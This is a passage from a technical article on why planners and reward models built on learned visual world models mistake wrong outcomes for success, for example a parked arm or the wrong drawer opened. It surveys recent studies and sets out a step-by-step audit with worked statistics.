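Augmentation needs only extra computing time, but it covers only the changes the programmer thought of. Random cropping worked best in tests by Han and colleagues, who suggest that colour changes hurt performance because they can alter the puck, and that covering patches of the image hurts because a patch can hide the robot's hand. Toso and colleagues randomised the background in 40% of the maze training data, which reduced DINO-WM's average drop in success from 21.5% to 7.8%. Success still dropped by 22% under a strong gradient outside the randomised range.

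Invariance training needs special data or extra losses. PA-SF must replay the same actions in every background for a sixth of its exploration in most tasks and a third in the door task. The backgrounds must also stay still during training. On a physical robot, someone would have to change the backdrop and put the object back each time. Toso and colleagues instead train a small network on top of the pretrained features, so that the distance between two states matches the discounted distance between their predicted next states. On the maze, this kept success at about 78% across backgrounds. On Push-T with only 1,000 training samples, it lowered success in the unaltered scene from 48% to 36%, but it averaged about 33% in altered scenes, compared with 25% for DINO-WM.

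### Invariance that removes the goal

An encoder can also ignore too much. The simulated kitchen that Mendonca and colleagues used includes a light switch, and an encoder that ignores lighting may be unable to tell whether the agent has turned on the light. An encoder that ignores colour would not distinguish the red puck from the blue one, even when the user wants only the red one moved.

No training can make an encoder ignore camera shifts and still track the puck's position on the table if a plain table fills the frame. A picture from a camera that slipped by three pixels is then identical to one in which the arm and puck both moved 4.8 cm. An encoder that gives the slipped picture the original embedding must also give that embedding to the picture with the moved puck, so the embedding can't encode where the puck is on the table. Telling the two cases apart requires a landmark in view,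 such as the table's edge.

Matching images from different backgrounds can also damage the embedding. When Han and colleagues left out the replayed actions and didn't make sure that matched images showed the same states, the embedding mixed different states together, and the agent failed to learn even in its training environments.

The loss that Toso and colleagues use can be minimized by giving every image the same embedding, so they add a term that forces each coordinate to vary. That term could make the embedding encode the background again, so they exempt the direction with the most variation from it. In their maze, that direction encoded the background and the layout, which never changed. If the walls moved between episodes, the same exemption might remove information the planner needs. A relighting check therefore has to move the object as well as the lamp, since an encoder that ignores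 both would pass a test that moves only the lamp.

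## When planners over learned world models trust a misleading goal distance

A planner recomputes the goal distance for every decision, so an error in it leads directly to a wrong action. The parked pusher that Sakib and colleagues observed came from such a planner.

### What the planner does

The planner turns a goal image into actions in six steps.

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into embeddings, z and z_g.
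2. The planner draws a few hundred random action sequences.
3. For each sequence, the predictor estimates the embedding that would follow the first action, then uses that estimate to predict the next one, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. The planner gives each sequence the cost ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², where ẑ_H is the last predicted embedding.
5. It keeps the cheapest sequences, centres a new random distribution on them and draws again. After several rounds, the sequences settle around a low-cost plan. This search is called the cross-entropy method (CEM).
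6. The robot carries out some or all of the plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

Three systems appear in most of this work. DINO-WM keeps the pretrained encoder DINOv2 fixed and trains only the predictor. V-JEPA 2 is an encoder pretrained on video, and V-JEPA 2-AC adds a predictor that takes robot actions as input. LeWorldModel (LeWM) trains a small encoder and a predictor together from recorded images and actions, and represents each image as 192 numbers. V-JEPA 2 sums absolute differences between embeddings, while the other two use squared differences. LeWM's released planner samples 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and looks 25 environment steps ahead.

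None of these systems needs a reward, and the user can change the task by supplying a new picture. But LeWM is trained only to predict the next embedding and to keep the embeddings spread out. No term in its loss relates the distance between two embeddings to the effort of getting from one scene to the other.

### Cost, predictor or search

A plan can fail in three ways. In a search failure, CEM never samples a good action sequence. In a prediction failure, the predictor forecasts an outcome that doesn't happen. In a cost failure, the goal distance ranks a bad outcome above a good one, even if both forecasts are exact. More search helps only with the first, and a better predictor helps only with the second.

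Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the planner's cost for an action sequence a as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a).

Here c_real(a) is the distance to the goal embedding from the image the camera would record after a, and ε(a) is the error caused by a wrong forecast. To find the cause of a failure, researchers take a known solution, such as the recorded actions that produced the goal image, and compute its cost with the planner's own model. If its cost is lower than that of every candidate CEM tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the predictor or the distance is at fault, and scoring the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones shows which.

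When the predictor is inaccurate, more search can make the chosen plan look better without improving it. Suppose N candidates have the same true cost, and the errors in their predicted costs are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which on average underestimates the true cost by up to about σ√(2 ln N). That is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000. CEM's later draws depend on its earlier ones, so the formula is only a guide. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also concludes that a low predicted distance is not enough evidence that a plan reaches the physical goal.

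### A dot, a wall and a doorway

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, published in August 2026 by the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh, isolates a failure of the planning objective in TwoRoom. In this simulated task, a wall with one doorway divides an arena seen from above, and a dot must reach the position shown in a goal image. Singh's reproduction of LeWM reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away in the recordings and 26% of those 100 steps away.

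The predictor was an obvious possible cause, because errors accumulate over a long forecast. Singh ran it forward on recorded clips and divided its error by the error of assuming that nothing moves. The ratio was 0.09 at 25 steps, the planner's horizon, and 0.19 at 75 steps, so the forecasts were still informative at three times that horizon.

He then encoded images of the dot at recorded positions and compared each pair's latent distance with its true distance. Over 7,140 pairs, the correlation was 0.426.

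| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

Pairs less than 20 units apart already have about three quarters of the largest mean latent distance. The mean is almost flat beyond 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120. If the dot is 130 units from its goal, a plan that takes it to 110 units and one that takes it to 150 have average latent distances that differ by less than 1%. Small irregularities in the embedding then determine which plan the planner chooses.

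The failures are consistent with the planner following a misleading goal distance. Of the 37 episodes that failed at 100 steps, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began, with a median final separation of 1.41 times the original. The planner succeeded in all episodes where the goal was less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140.

Most of these episodes are probably not strictly false matches, since a dot that stops 100 units away typically has a latent distance near the maximum. A threshold on the final distance would catch such a failure. The planner failed because it had to compare several bad outcomes, and the distance didn't indicate which was less bad.

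### Two replacement costs

The embedding did contain the dot's position. Singh fitted a linear readout to the embeddings of 350 rendered positions and tested it on 150 others, where it recovered the position with an R² of 0.992 (1 is perfect) and an average error of 1.72 units. The readout could extract the two coordinates that matter, whereas the plain distance adds up differences over all 192 numbers in the embedding.

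He kept the encoder and predictor frozen and tried two other measures of distance to the goal. The first is the distance between positions decoded by the linear readout. The second is the number of steps between two frames, estimated by a small network trained on recorded frames whose separation in time is known. The table shows the share of 50 episodes that reached the goal.

| Model weights | Goal | Latent distance | Decoded position | Learned step count |
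|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's reproduction | 25 steps away | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Singh's reproduction | 100 steps away | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Released by LeWM's authors | 100 steps away | 14% | 70% | 34% |

On Singh's weights, changing only the cost made far goals as easy as near ones. The learned cost did best there, although it tracked straight-line distance less well than the decoded position did (a correlation of 0.82 against 0.99). The decoded position does not account for the wall. For pairs equally far apart in a straight line, the learned cost was 24% higher when the wall lay between them, while the squared latent distance was 4% lower.

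With the official LeWM weights, the order reversed and the linear readout did better than the step-count network. The network had learned from embeddings of real frames, but the planner applied it to predicted ones. Its average error rose only from 12.5 to 12.9 frames with Singh's accurate predictor, but from 10.4 to 18.0 with the official weights. Training the network on predicted embeddings as well cut the increase to 11%, and the 34% in the table includes that correction. Singh attributes the linear readout's lead to its degrading more gently when its inputs drift. Anyone who learns a cost function therefore has to train it on the predictor's output and compare it with a simple alternative.

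Singh also compared four sets of weights. Their success rates on far goals were 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%, and the rank correlations between latent and true distance were 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42, in the same order. The paper's figures don't quite support Singh's claim that success ran inversely to prediction accuracy, because the released weights had a larger prediction error than the model at 26% (0.410 against 0.116) and still planned worse. The weights also differed in history length, action format and pixel normalisation, so the comparison can't show why latent distance tracked true distance better in some than in others.

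The evidence comes from one environment, TwoRoom, which has no arm or object, and from one training run for each set of weights. Singh also produced the reproduction that supplies the baselines. The linear readout must be trained on known positions. However, a second team has since found the same failure.

### Measuring the distance along stored frames

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* retrained LeWM and mapped the planning cost in TwoRoom by placing the dot at each of 1,882 positions. For one goal, the latent distance ranked positions within 12 pixels of the goal almost correctly (rank correlation 0.91), but the correlation over the whole arena was −0.17. The maps also showed low-cost patches far from the goal. In three failed episodes, the dot stopped among the lowest-cost 5%, 30% and 3% of positions while still 93, 109 and 83 pixels from the goal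 by the shortest route. These failures come closer to false matches, because the planner had found positions with low cost.

The paper's explanation is that the embeddings lie near a curved surface inside the 192-dimensional space. On a rolled-up sheet of paper, two points on neighbouring layers are close through the air and far apart along the paper. The usual cost measures through the air. To measure along the surface, the program encodes 5,000 training frames and links two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. With D_ij the length of the shortest path from frame v_i to frame v_j, the cost of a predicted embedding q for goal g is

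C(q, g) = min over i, j of ‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − g‖,

where v_i and v_j are among the four stored frames nearest to q and to g. If q and g are already close neighbours, the program uses the plain distance. The encoder, the predictor and CEM stay as they were, and planning takes at most 7% longer.

In TwoRoom, success on goals 75 steps away rose from 27% to 95%. In Reacher, where a two-link arm has to match a pictured pose, success rose from 81% to 100% at 100 steps. Using straight distances between the same stored frames, without the paths, brought much smaller gains or none.

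The experimenters then replaced the learned predictor with the simulator. They tested 100 start and goal pairs in each setting, including two tasks with objects. In Cube, a gripper must move a cube to within 4 cm of its target. In Push-T, both the pusher and the T-shaped block must end near their positions in the goal image.

| Task and goal distance | Latent distance, learned predictor | Latent distance, exact predictor | Graph cost, learned predictor | Graph cost, exact predictor |
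|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 steps | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 25 steps | 44% | 56% | 59% | 76% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 25 steps | 90% | 94% | 88% | 95% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| Push-T, 100 steps | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In TwoRoom, the cost function caused nearly all the failures. Planning with the plain distance did slightly worse with exact forecasts than with the learned predictor. In 11 of the 16 nearby goals that the planner missed with exact forecasts, the dot stopped beside the doorway, where any move towards the goal would first have raised the cost. With the learned predictor, the planner reached all 11, possibly because prediction errors happened to lower the estimated cost of moving on.

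Cube and Push-T had both kinds of failure. Changing the cost and making the forecasts exact each helped, and together they raised success on Cube at 100 steps from 31% to 74%. About a quarter of Cube goals and two thirds of the farthest Push-T goals still failed. The paper suggests that contact is part of the reason. A gripper holding the cube can lift it and one a few millimetres away can't, but the two scenes look nearly the same and may be neighbours in the graph. Two-way links also can't represent the fact that pushing a block away is easier than getting it back.

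Search was a minor cause of failure at long range. Quadrupling the number of CEM candidates at the farthest goals raised the success rate with the plain distance by at most 3.2 points on any task.

The graph needs enough stored frames. With 2,500 frames instead of 5,000, it gained one link that crossed the TwoRoom wall, and success at 75 steps fell from 96% to 73%. Linking each frame to up to 60 neighbours reduced success to 45%. The five variants that did much worse were the only ones with links through the wall. All the start and goal pairs came from episodes the world model had trained on, so it is unclear how the method would work with a photograph of an unfamiliar scene.

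### Fitting the cost to the planner's own successes

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* starts from the same observation that latent distance works near the goal. Its planner uses I-JEPA, another pretrained image encoder, on two tasks in which a ball must reach a goal position. DotWall has two rooms and a doorway, and PointMaze is a U-shaped corridor. A small network, the adapter, transforms the predicted and goal embeddings before the planner compares them. At first, the adapter leaves the embeddings unchanged.

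The planner begins with starts close to the goal, where it usually succeeds. The program then takes pairs of frames from each successful attempt and trains the adapter to give the later frame l a lower cost than the earlier frame e, by at least a margin m:

loss = max(0, m + c(l, g) − c(e, g)).

With the improved cost function, the planner can succeed from slightly farther away. The program then repeats the cycle, widening the band of starting positions each time until they cover the arena. The program also removes loops in which the ball returned to an earlier position. For DotWall, this process took 6,121 practice attempts, of which 5,721 succeeded.

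On 50 held-out cases, success rose from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in PointMaze. Most of the gain came from goals that require a detour. When the ball and the goal were in different rooms, success went from 6 of 25 to 24 of 25.

In layouts with the wall and doorway moved, the adapted cost ranked 85.8% of position pairs correctly, compared with 71.9% for the original cost. For positions in the room opposite the goal, the original cost scored 48.5%, no better than chance. The experimenters didn't run the planner in these layouts, so the test covers only the ranking.

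The method needs no distance labels, but it does need a success signal for each attempt and a way to place the ball at chosen starting points. The number of starting points needed grows quickly with the number of things that can move. The method could also fail on a tabletop pushing task in a way the paper doesn't test. Early and late frames of a successful push may differ most in the arm's position, so the adapter could learn to score the arm's progress.

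### Goals farther away than the planner looks

A planner's cost can be misleading even with a perfect predictor and the true state. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners on Meta-World, training predictors on top of five frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2. At points along an expert demonstration, they compared the cost of the expert's next actions with the costs of 100 random action sequences. They call a target within range if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences had a lower cost than the expert's actions.

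When the planner simulated five control steps, the range was five to ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the experts needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. A predictor 81 times larger forecast better but had the same range. In one drawer-closing test with a target 20 steps ahead, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert, but none did when the planner simulated all 20 steps.

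The experimenters then used the simulator as a perfect predictor and measured the true distance of the hand, gripper and object from the target state. Success over 16 tasks fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps ahead to 20 while the planner still looked five steps ahead. The learned model, with its own latent cost, reached 40% at 20 steps. Alrasheed and colleagues explain that using a distance as the cost means assuming every good action brings the scene closer to the target, while real tasks often need a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping. The arm that has to leave its pictured pose has the same problem. The distance includes the hand as well as the object, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the short look-ahead from that of the hand's weight in the score.

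They tried several repairs with V-JEPA 2.1, over 320 episodes each. The planner could see the real scene after every step.

| Target and look-ahead | Success |
|---|---|
| Picture of the finished task, 5 steps imagined | 30% |
| Same picture, 30 steps imagined, same computation | 47% |
| Same picture, 30 steps imagined, six times the computation | 52% |
| Demonstration frames 5 steps ahead, 5 steps imagined | 76% |

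The demonstration frames come from an expert doing the same episode, so a user with only a goal picture doesn't have them. The longer look-ahead needs nothing extra, but it left about half of the episodes unsolved. In a separate check on three tasks that always failed, using ten times as many candidates still produced no successes in 60 episodes.

These results are compatible with Singh's because the two planners used different costs. Singh's new cost measured progress along the route, so a 25-step plan could show an improvement, which let his planner reach goals 100 steps away while looking only 25 steps ahead. Alrasheed and colleagues kept a cost that measures closeness to the goal. They also tried costs learned from demonstrations, but cosine distance worked at least as well in control. The TwoRoom repair hasn't carried over to their manipulation tasks so far.

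Their evidence from physical robots is limited to recorded data. On 2,958 episodes from a WidowX arm, the learned predictors had ranges of zero to five recorded steps. V-JEPA 2-AC, which was trained on different robot data, favoured the recorded actions when the target was one step ahead but performed close to chance when it was ten steps ahead.

### When an object has to move

Jia and colleagues found that the cause of failure on short tasks varies by task. On Push-T, with goals 30 steps away, DINO-WM failed 20 of 64 tasks. In 17 of the 20, the known solution had a smaller goal distance than all 900 recorded candidates, so the planner would have picked it if CEM had drawn it. Only 11 of the 64 tasks failed when they judged the block alone, so in at least nine of the 20 failures the block was in place and the pusher wasn't, which is the opposite of a false match on the arm. With goals twice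 as far away, half of the failures did not come from the search.

This doesn't conflict with the graph study, where extra search helped slightly. That study used LeWM and quadrupled the candidates only for the farthest goals. Near the goal, the latent distance is good enough for better candidates to help.

On Meta-World, the known solution never had a lower cost than CEM's candidates. Jia and colleagues checked how well the cost separated successes from failures, using the probability that a random success scores better than a random failure. This probability was 0.94 when they scored the frame the simulator reached and 0.54, near chance, when they scored the predicted frame. In one case, the model predicted an open door, but the door stayed half open. Averaging the actions of the 30 most similar demonstrations, without a model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose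 among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

Jia and colleagues therefore blame the predictor, but the planner that Sakib and colleagues tested on Meta-World failed even with an exact simulator. The results probably differ because of how far away the goals were. Jia and colleagues used short tasks whose goals the planner could reach within one plan. Sakib and colleagues used a picture of the finished task as the goal, and their planner did well once they gave it a nearer target. For nearby targets, the distance measured on real images seems sound and the forecasts limit the planner, while for a distant goal picture the distance measure fails first.

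Unlike a false match, a wrong forecast of success shows up in the next camera image, whose embedding is far from the goal's. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) used this to sort LeWM's failures on Cube. In 35 of 52 failed episodes, the planning cost rose more than fivefold once the planner had seen the result of its actions. With a different predictor, such failures fell from 23.3% of all 150 episodes to 2.0%. LeWM's other 17 failures showed no such rise. Some may be false matches and others may have had a high cost from the start, so an auditor would have to check where the cube was. Comparing the costs before and after is a rough test because they come from different stages of the search.

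Repairs that nearly solve navigation help less with object manipulation. In *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave the planner a second embedding for long routes and changed how they trained the predictors. At 100 steps, success rose from LeWM's 27% to 92.5% in TwoRoom, but only from 20% to 41% on Push-T and from 54% to 68% on Cube. The graph-cost paper reported 35% for LeWM on Cube at the same distance, after discarding start and goal pairs that already met the success criterion. A planner can pass such pairs by doing nothing, and by an earlier count they made up 38% of randomly drawn Cube pairs.

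The largest gain on an object task came from restricting the route to recorded motion. Sakib and colleagues also built a graph of stored frames, but they used it to pick a nearby target and kept the plain latent distance. When they let the shortest path jump freely between similar frames from different episodes, only 29% of its steps carried recorded motion of the T-shaped block. A typical jump moved the block 22 pixels without a push. Planning towards targets three links ahead on such paths solved 30% of Push-T goals 150 steps away. When they counted each jump as three times the length of a recorded step, the path mostly followed real pushes and success rose to 71%. The method works only if the recordings contain the pushes the task needs.

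## Testing an agent for false matches

An image-goal agent's own score can't reveal a false match, so an auditor needs measurements that the agent never receives. An audit can run in six steps, starting with logging three errors for every episode to find how often false matches occur. The auditor then uses crossed images, a scatter plot, a probe and a retraining run to narrow down the cause, and relights the scene to check whether the results depend on the lamp. The worked example uses the puck table again, with a tolerance δ of 4 cm.

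### Step 1: log three errors from the same frame

At the end of each episode, the program records the latent distance to the goal image, the puck's distance from its target and the hand's distance from its pictured position. All three should come from the same frame. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a video-language model, counts an episode as successful if the task's success condition holds at any time step. It hides the success signal from the agent and the reward model, as an audit should. But if an auditor combined the any-time criterion with the latent distance from the final frame, a puck that slid across its target and off again would count as a success.

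The log should also record whether the hand touched the puck and the puck's starting error, because an agent can pass by doing nothing if the puck starts close enough. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) sorts Push-T failures by whether they happened before or after contact, and reports none before contact when the planner minimized latent distance. The planner reached the block but pushed it badly, which is a different fault from parking the arm without touching the block.

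The ground-truth metric should exclude the arm unless the user cares about it. Jia and colleagues score Push-T both ways. Object success requires the block to end within 20 units of its goal position, on a 512-unit-wide canvas, and within 20° of its goal angle. Full success also counts the pusher's position.

The auditor should set the latent threshold ε before looking at the results. One way is to photograph 20 finished scenes, with the arm posed as in the goal image, and choose an ε at least as large as most of their latent distances to that image.

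Here is an illustrative audit of 100 episodes:

| | Puck within 4 cm | Puck farther away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Latent distance within ε** | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| **Latent distance above ε** | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The latent success rate is 60% and the true success rate is 24%. The false-match rate is the share of episodes inside the threshold that fail the ground-truth test, 39 of 60, or 65%. With p = 0.65, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the Wilson 95% interval is

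(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

or about 52% to 76%. It covers only the luck of which episodes the auditor ran. A second training run of the same agent could fall outside it.

The same 39 episodes are 39% of all episodes and 51% of the failures, so a report should give the counts. It should also compare the failure rate inside the threshold with the overall rate of about 76%, which is the rate we would expect there if the latent distance were unrelated to the puck. Here 65% of episodes fail inside the threshold and 92.5% fail outside it, so the distance carries some information about the puck, but far too little to measure success.

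The arm error helps explain the 39 episodes. Suppose in 33 of them the hand is within 2 cm of its position in the goal image and the puck has moved less than 1 cm. Those 33 episodes are arm matches, while in the other six the agent pushed the puck but stopped before it reached the goal.

### Moving the threshold

The auditor can recount the same 100 episodes at other thresholds. These counts are also illustrative.

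| Episodes inside the threshold | True successes among them | False matches | False-match rate (95% interval) | Successes left outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% (24–76) | 19 |
| 30 | 12 | 18 | 60% (42–75) | 12 |
| 60 | 21 | 39 | 65% (52–76) | 3 |
| 80 | 24 | 56 | 70% (59–79) | 0 |

Tightening the threshold until only ten episodes pass still leaves five false matches and misses 19 of the 24 successes. The false-match rate would have fallen towards zero if the original threshold had only been too loose, so the persistently high rate suggests a problem with the embedding distance itself.

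If the program also uses the threshold to assign rewards, false matches may do more harm than missed ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested simulated reward models and found that rewards for things the agent had not done hurt learning more than missing rewards did. That favours a tight threshold during training.

A threshold-free summary is the AUROC, the probability that a random success scores better than a random failure. If distances are spread evenly within each band of the table, it is about 0.73 here. That figure can hide the failures that matter most. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied Robometer, a model that scores a robot's camera frames against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of .850, but from episodes in which the robot opened the upper drawer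 with only .539, which is barely better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average,

A(all failures) = λ · A(wrong object) + (1 − λ) · A(other failures),

where λ is the wrong-object share of the failures. Here λ was about 0.17, so easy failures dominated the average.

An auditor can split the illustrative failures the same way, using arm matches instead of wrong-drawer episodes. If the six other false matches are spread like the 33 arm matches, the latent distance has an AUROC of about 0.91 against ordinary failures and 0.50 against arm matches, so it separates finished tasks from arm matches no better than chance.

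### Step 2: score crossed images

The next test needs no trained agent. The auditor makes two altered versions of the scene in the goal image. In one, the arm keeps its pictured pose but the puck is in the wrong place. In the other, the puck is on its target but the arm is somewhere else. The program then computes the distance from each image to the goal.

The earlier 84 by 84 pixel example gives these squared distances for raw pixels and for the linear VAEs with 25 and six coordinates:

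| Distance | Arm right, puck wrong | Puck right, arm wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50 | 1,800 | 36 |
| VAE, 25 coordinates | 8.0 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| VAE, six coordinates | 0 | 11.9 | No finite value |

A ratio above 1 means that the false match is closer to the goal embedding than the finished task is. A zero in the first column means that no threshold can exclude the false match. A ratio near 1 is better, but the agent can still learn to match the arm first.

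The result depends on how far the auditor moves the hand and the object. Sakib and colleagues got their hand-to-object ratios of 2.6 to 14 from this kind of test, using 30 placements per task and computing the joint angles that put the hand where they wanted it. They moved the hand and the object by different amounts, so those ratios are not weights per centimetre. An auditor who wants a weight per centimetre should move both by the same amount, in several directions. The hand should stay clear of the puck in most placements, but a few extra placements should have it cover the puck to test for a different fault.

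The embedding distance between two images of an unchanged scene gives the noise floor. If misplacing the puck changes the distance no more than retaking the photograph does, the distance effectively does not measure the puck's position.

Luo and colleagues used the same idea to find out why the wrong-drawer episodes scored high. After each episode, they copied the simulator's state, returned the objects that the instruction didn't name to their starting positions, rendered the frames again and rescored them. The mean score fell from .61 to .19 for the wrong-drawer episodes but only from .64 to .61 for the successes, so most of the wrong-drawer score had come from the upper drawer's movement. As a control, they rendered the unchanged final state a second time and trained on that score. The policy still opened the wrong drawer more often, so re-rendering alone did not explain the improvement.

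If the reward model takes a text instruction as input, the auditor can keep the video and change the instruction so that the two no longer match. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* reports that its vision-language reward models gave high scores to such mismatched pairs.

### Step 3: plot latent distance against object error

Crossed images cover a few chosen placements. A scatter plot like the one that Wang and colleagues made for ROLL can cover several hundred.

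Making the plot twice is more informative. In the first version, the arm stays in its pose from the goal image and only the puck moves. In the second, both vary. If the points rise steadily in the first plot but form a cloud in the second, the distance responds to the puck, but changes in the arm's pose hide the effect. If even the first plot is flat, either the embedding doesn't encode the puck or the distance gives it almost no weight, and the probe in the next step can distinguish between these cases.

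A single correlation for the whole plot can mislead. In a simulated maze, Sakib and colleagues found a rank correlation between latent distance and true walking distance of 0.97 near the goal and 0.17 far from it, so the auditor should compute it separately for near and far scenes. Position and orientation also need separate plots. Zhao and colleagues gave their planner a second embedding for long routes. They found that it tracked the Push-T block's position better than LeWorldModel's embedding did, but they could not distinguish the two on the block's orientation.

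For a planner, the relevant scenes are the outcomes it chooses between. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, drew 64 action sequences for each start and goal, ran them in the simulator and compared the planner's ranking with the true one. They repeated this as the planner's search narrowed. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, the rank correlation was 0.40 among the first random plans, 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final candidates. The last figure is the least surprising, because the final candidates have similar outcomes.

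An audit for false matches would need to change two details of that test. The test's true cost includes the pusher's position and speed, so a distance that tracked only the pusher could still correlate well with it. Measuring only the block would avoid this. On Cube, the random plans rarely touched the cube, so too many true costs were identical to support a rank correlation. Adding recorded episodes in which the object moves would solve that.

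A good diagnostic score doesn't always predict success. *VIScore* (2026) reports a pooled correlation of 0.88 between its diagnostic and planning success, but the relationship was reversed on Cube. Success there depends on whether the gripper is holding the cube, which the diagnostic doesn't measure.

### Step 4: train a probe for the object's position

A probe is a small model that tries to read the puck's position out of the frozen embedding. The usual choice is ridge regression, which picks a matrix W and an offset b to minimise

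Σ ‖W e(s_i) + b − p_i‖² + α‖W‖²,

where p_i is the puck's true position in image s_i and α discourages large weights. The auditor then tests it on scenes that it has not seen. Neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical, so whole episodes have to go to either fitting or testing, as Zhao and colleagues arranged.

If the hand is next to the puck in most training images, a probe can also learn to predict the puck's position from the hand's. Training the probe on images in which the auditor places the two independently, as in the crossed test, prevents this.

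Probe accuracy often appears as R², the share of the position's variance that the probe explains, but an error in centimetres is easier to judge. If the puck is equally likely to be anywhere along a 30 cm stretch of table, its standard deviation is 8.7 cm, and the probe's typical error is 8.7 · √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.99 gives a typical error of about 0.9 cm, while an R² of 0.79 gives 4 cm, which is as large as the tolerance.

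If the probe is accurate but the plot from step 3 is poor, the distance doesn't reflect information that the embedding contains. This happened in TwoRoom, where *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* fixed planning by changing only the cost function. If the probe is inaccurate, the encoder probably needs retraining, but the auditor should first try a small neural network as the probe, since a linear one can miss information in the embedding.

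High probe accuracy is weak evidence that the embedding distance is useful for planning. Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained four versions of a world model on Push-T whose probe scores differed by at most 0.03 in R², but their planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. Part of this spread came from training each model for only one epoch. After longer training, the best version led the standard model by only 2.7 points. Rank agreement didn't fully explain the spread either, since the version with the highest agreement, 0.42, succeeded in 64.0% of episodes, while one with 0.41 succeeded in 92.7%. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) likewise concludes that a task-relevant state can be decodable and still have little influence on planning.

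### Step 5: retrain with the true reward

An agent may leave the puck untouched because its distance measure is faulty or because its policy is weak. To find out which, the builder retrains the agent and changes only the reward, which becomes the negative of the puck's true distance from its target. The policy's inputs, network, practice goals, exploration and number of steps stay the same. An oracle that also sees true positions, like RIG's, changes both the reward and the policy's inputs.

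| True-reward agent | Latent-reward agent | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the puck | Ignores the puck | The latent reward is at fault |
| Ignores the puck | Ignores the puck | Exploration, the network or the training budget is too weak; the latent reward may be bad as well |
| Moves the puck | Moves the puck | The latent reward is good enough for this task |
| Ignores the puck | Moves the puck | The true reward is hard to learn from, and needs reshaping before the test can settle anything |

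Luo and colleagues ran this comparison on the drawer task. Their initial policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of simulated episodes and the wrong one in 14.1%. They then trained it further against either Robometer or the simulator's measure of task completion, with the same optimiser and budget.

| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
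| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have approved the Robometer policy. Since only the reward differed, it must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues used five training runs per reward and report p = .008 from an exact permutation test. The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs per reward, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so even perfect separation would not reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With four runs per reward, the smallest is 2/70, about 0.03.

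Two checks take less work than retraining and can be done first. One needs two episodes. In the first, a script moves the hand to its position in the goal image and keeps it there. In the second, a person steers the arm to complete the push and return the hand to that position. If staying parked earns more total reward under the agent's own discount factor, better training won't help.

The other check comes from Luo and colleagues. The builder runs the initial policy once, sorts the episodes into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and scores them all with the candidate reward. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the initial policy. As the penalty weakens from a very high value, the logarithm of the frequency of an outcome c changes at the rate

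E[r | c] − E[r],

the outcome's average reward minus the average over all episodes. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above average, even when successes score higher still. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer episodes averaged .61, successes .64 and all episodes .32, so the rule predicted more of both.

When an outcome can replace only certain others, the average should include only those. In a stacking task, the robot mostly chose between the right cube and a decoy, so Luo and colleagues compared the scores of those two. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the placement that the rule flagged and eliminated them in two other placements. The rule's prediction held in all nine studies, and in seven of them it was made before training.

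Someone building an image-goal agent could sort the initial policy's episodes into successes, arm matches and other failures, and apply the same rule. This extrapolates from the work of Luo and colleagues, who tested rewards based on an instruction rather than a goal image. They also describe the rule as a first-order approximation, since fine-tuning creates behaviour that the initial policy never showed. An agent that starts from random movement will change much more than their policy did.

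An auditor can test a planner without retraining it, either by replacing its cost function with the object's true distance from the goal or, as Jia and colleagues did, by scoring a known solution with the existing cost function. On 96 official Push-T episodes from recordings that the models had not seen, the known solution had a lower cost than every candidate in 29 of 34 failures for DINO-WM and 23 of 28 for a second planner, JEPA-WM. Those failures came from the search, but Jia and colleagues caution that labeling a failure this way doesn't guarantee that more search will succeed, and that the opposite label doesn't prove that the search missed nothing.

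### Step 6: relight the scene

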